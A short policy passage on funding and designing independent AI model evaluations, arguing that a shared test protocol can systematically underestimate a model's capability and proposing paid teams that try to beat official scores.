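Pooled money should fund all of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture itself, as it does now.

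The weakest point is the shared test protocol. The official, the reviewer and the arbitrators' experts would all rely on it, so they would all repeat its mistakes. Suppose the model's true success rate is 60%, but poor prompts in the protocol lower the measured rate to 40%. The model would score below the pass mark about 76% of the time, and more tests under the same protocol would only make everyone more confident in the wrong answer. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their credentials. That body would catch auditors who ignored the protocol but would miss errors in the protocol itself.

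The evaluator in the invented dispute found the problem because it was free to test the model in its own way. The design should protect that freedom by paying a few teams to beat the official score by any method. When a team succeeds, the safeguard should take effect before the standards body decides whether to change the protocol.
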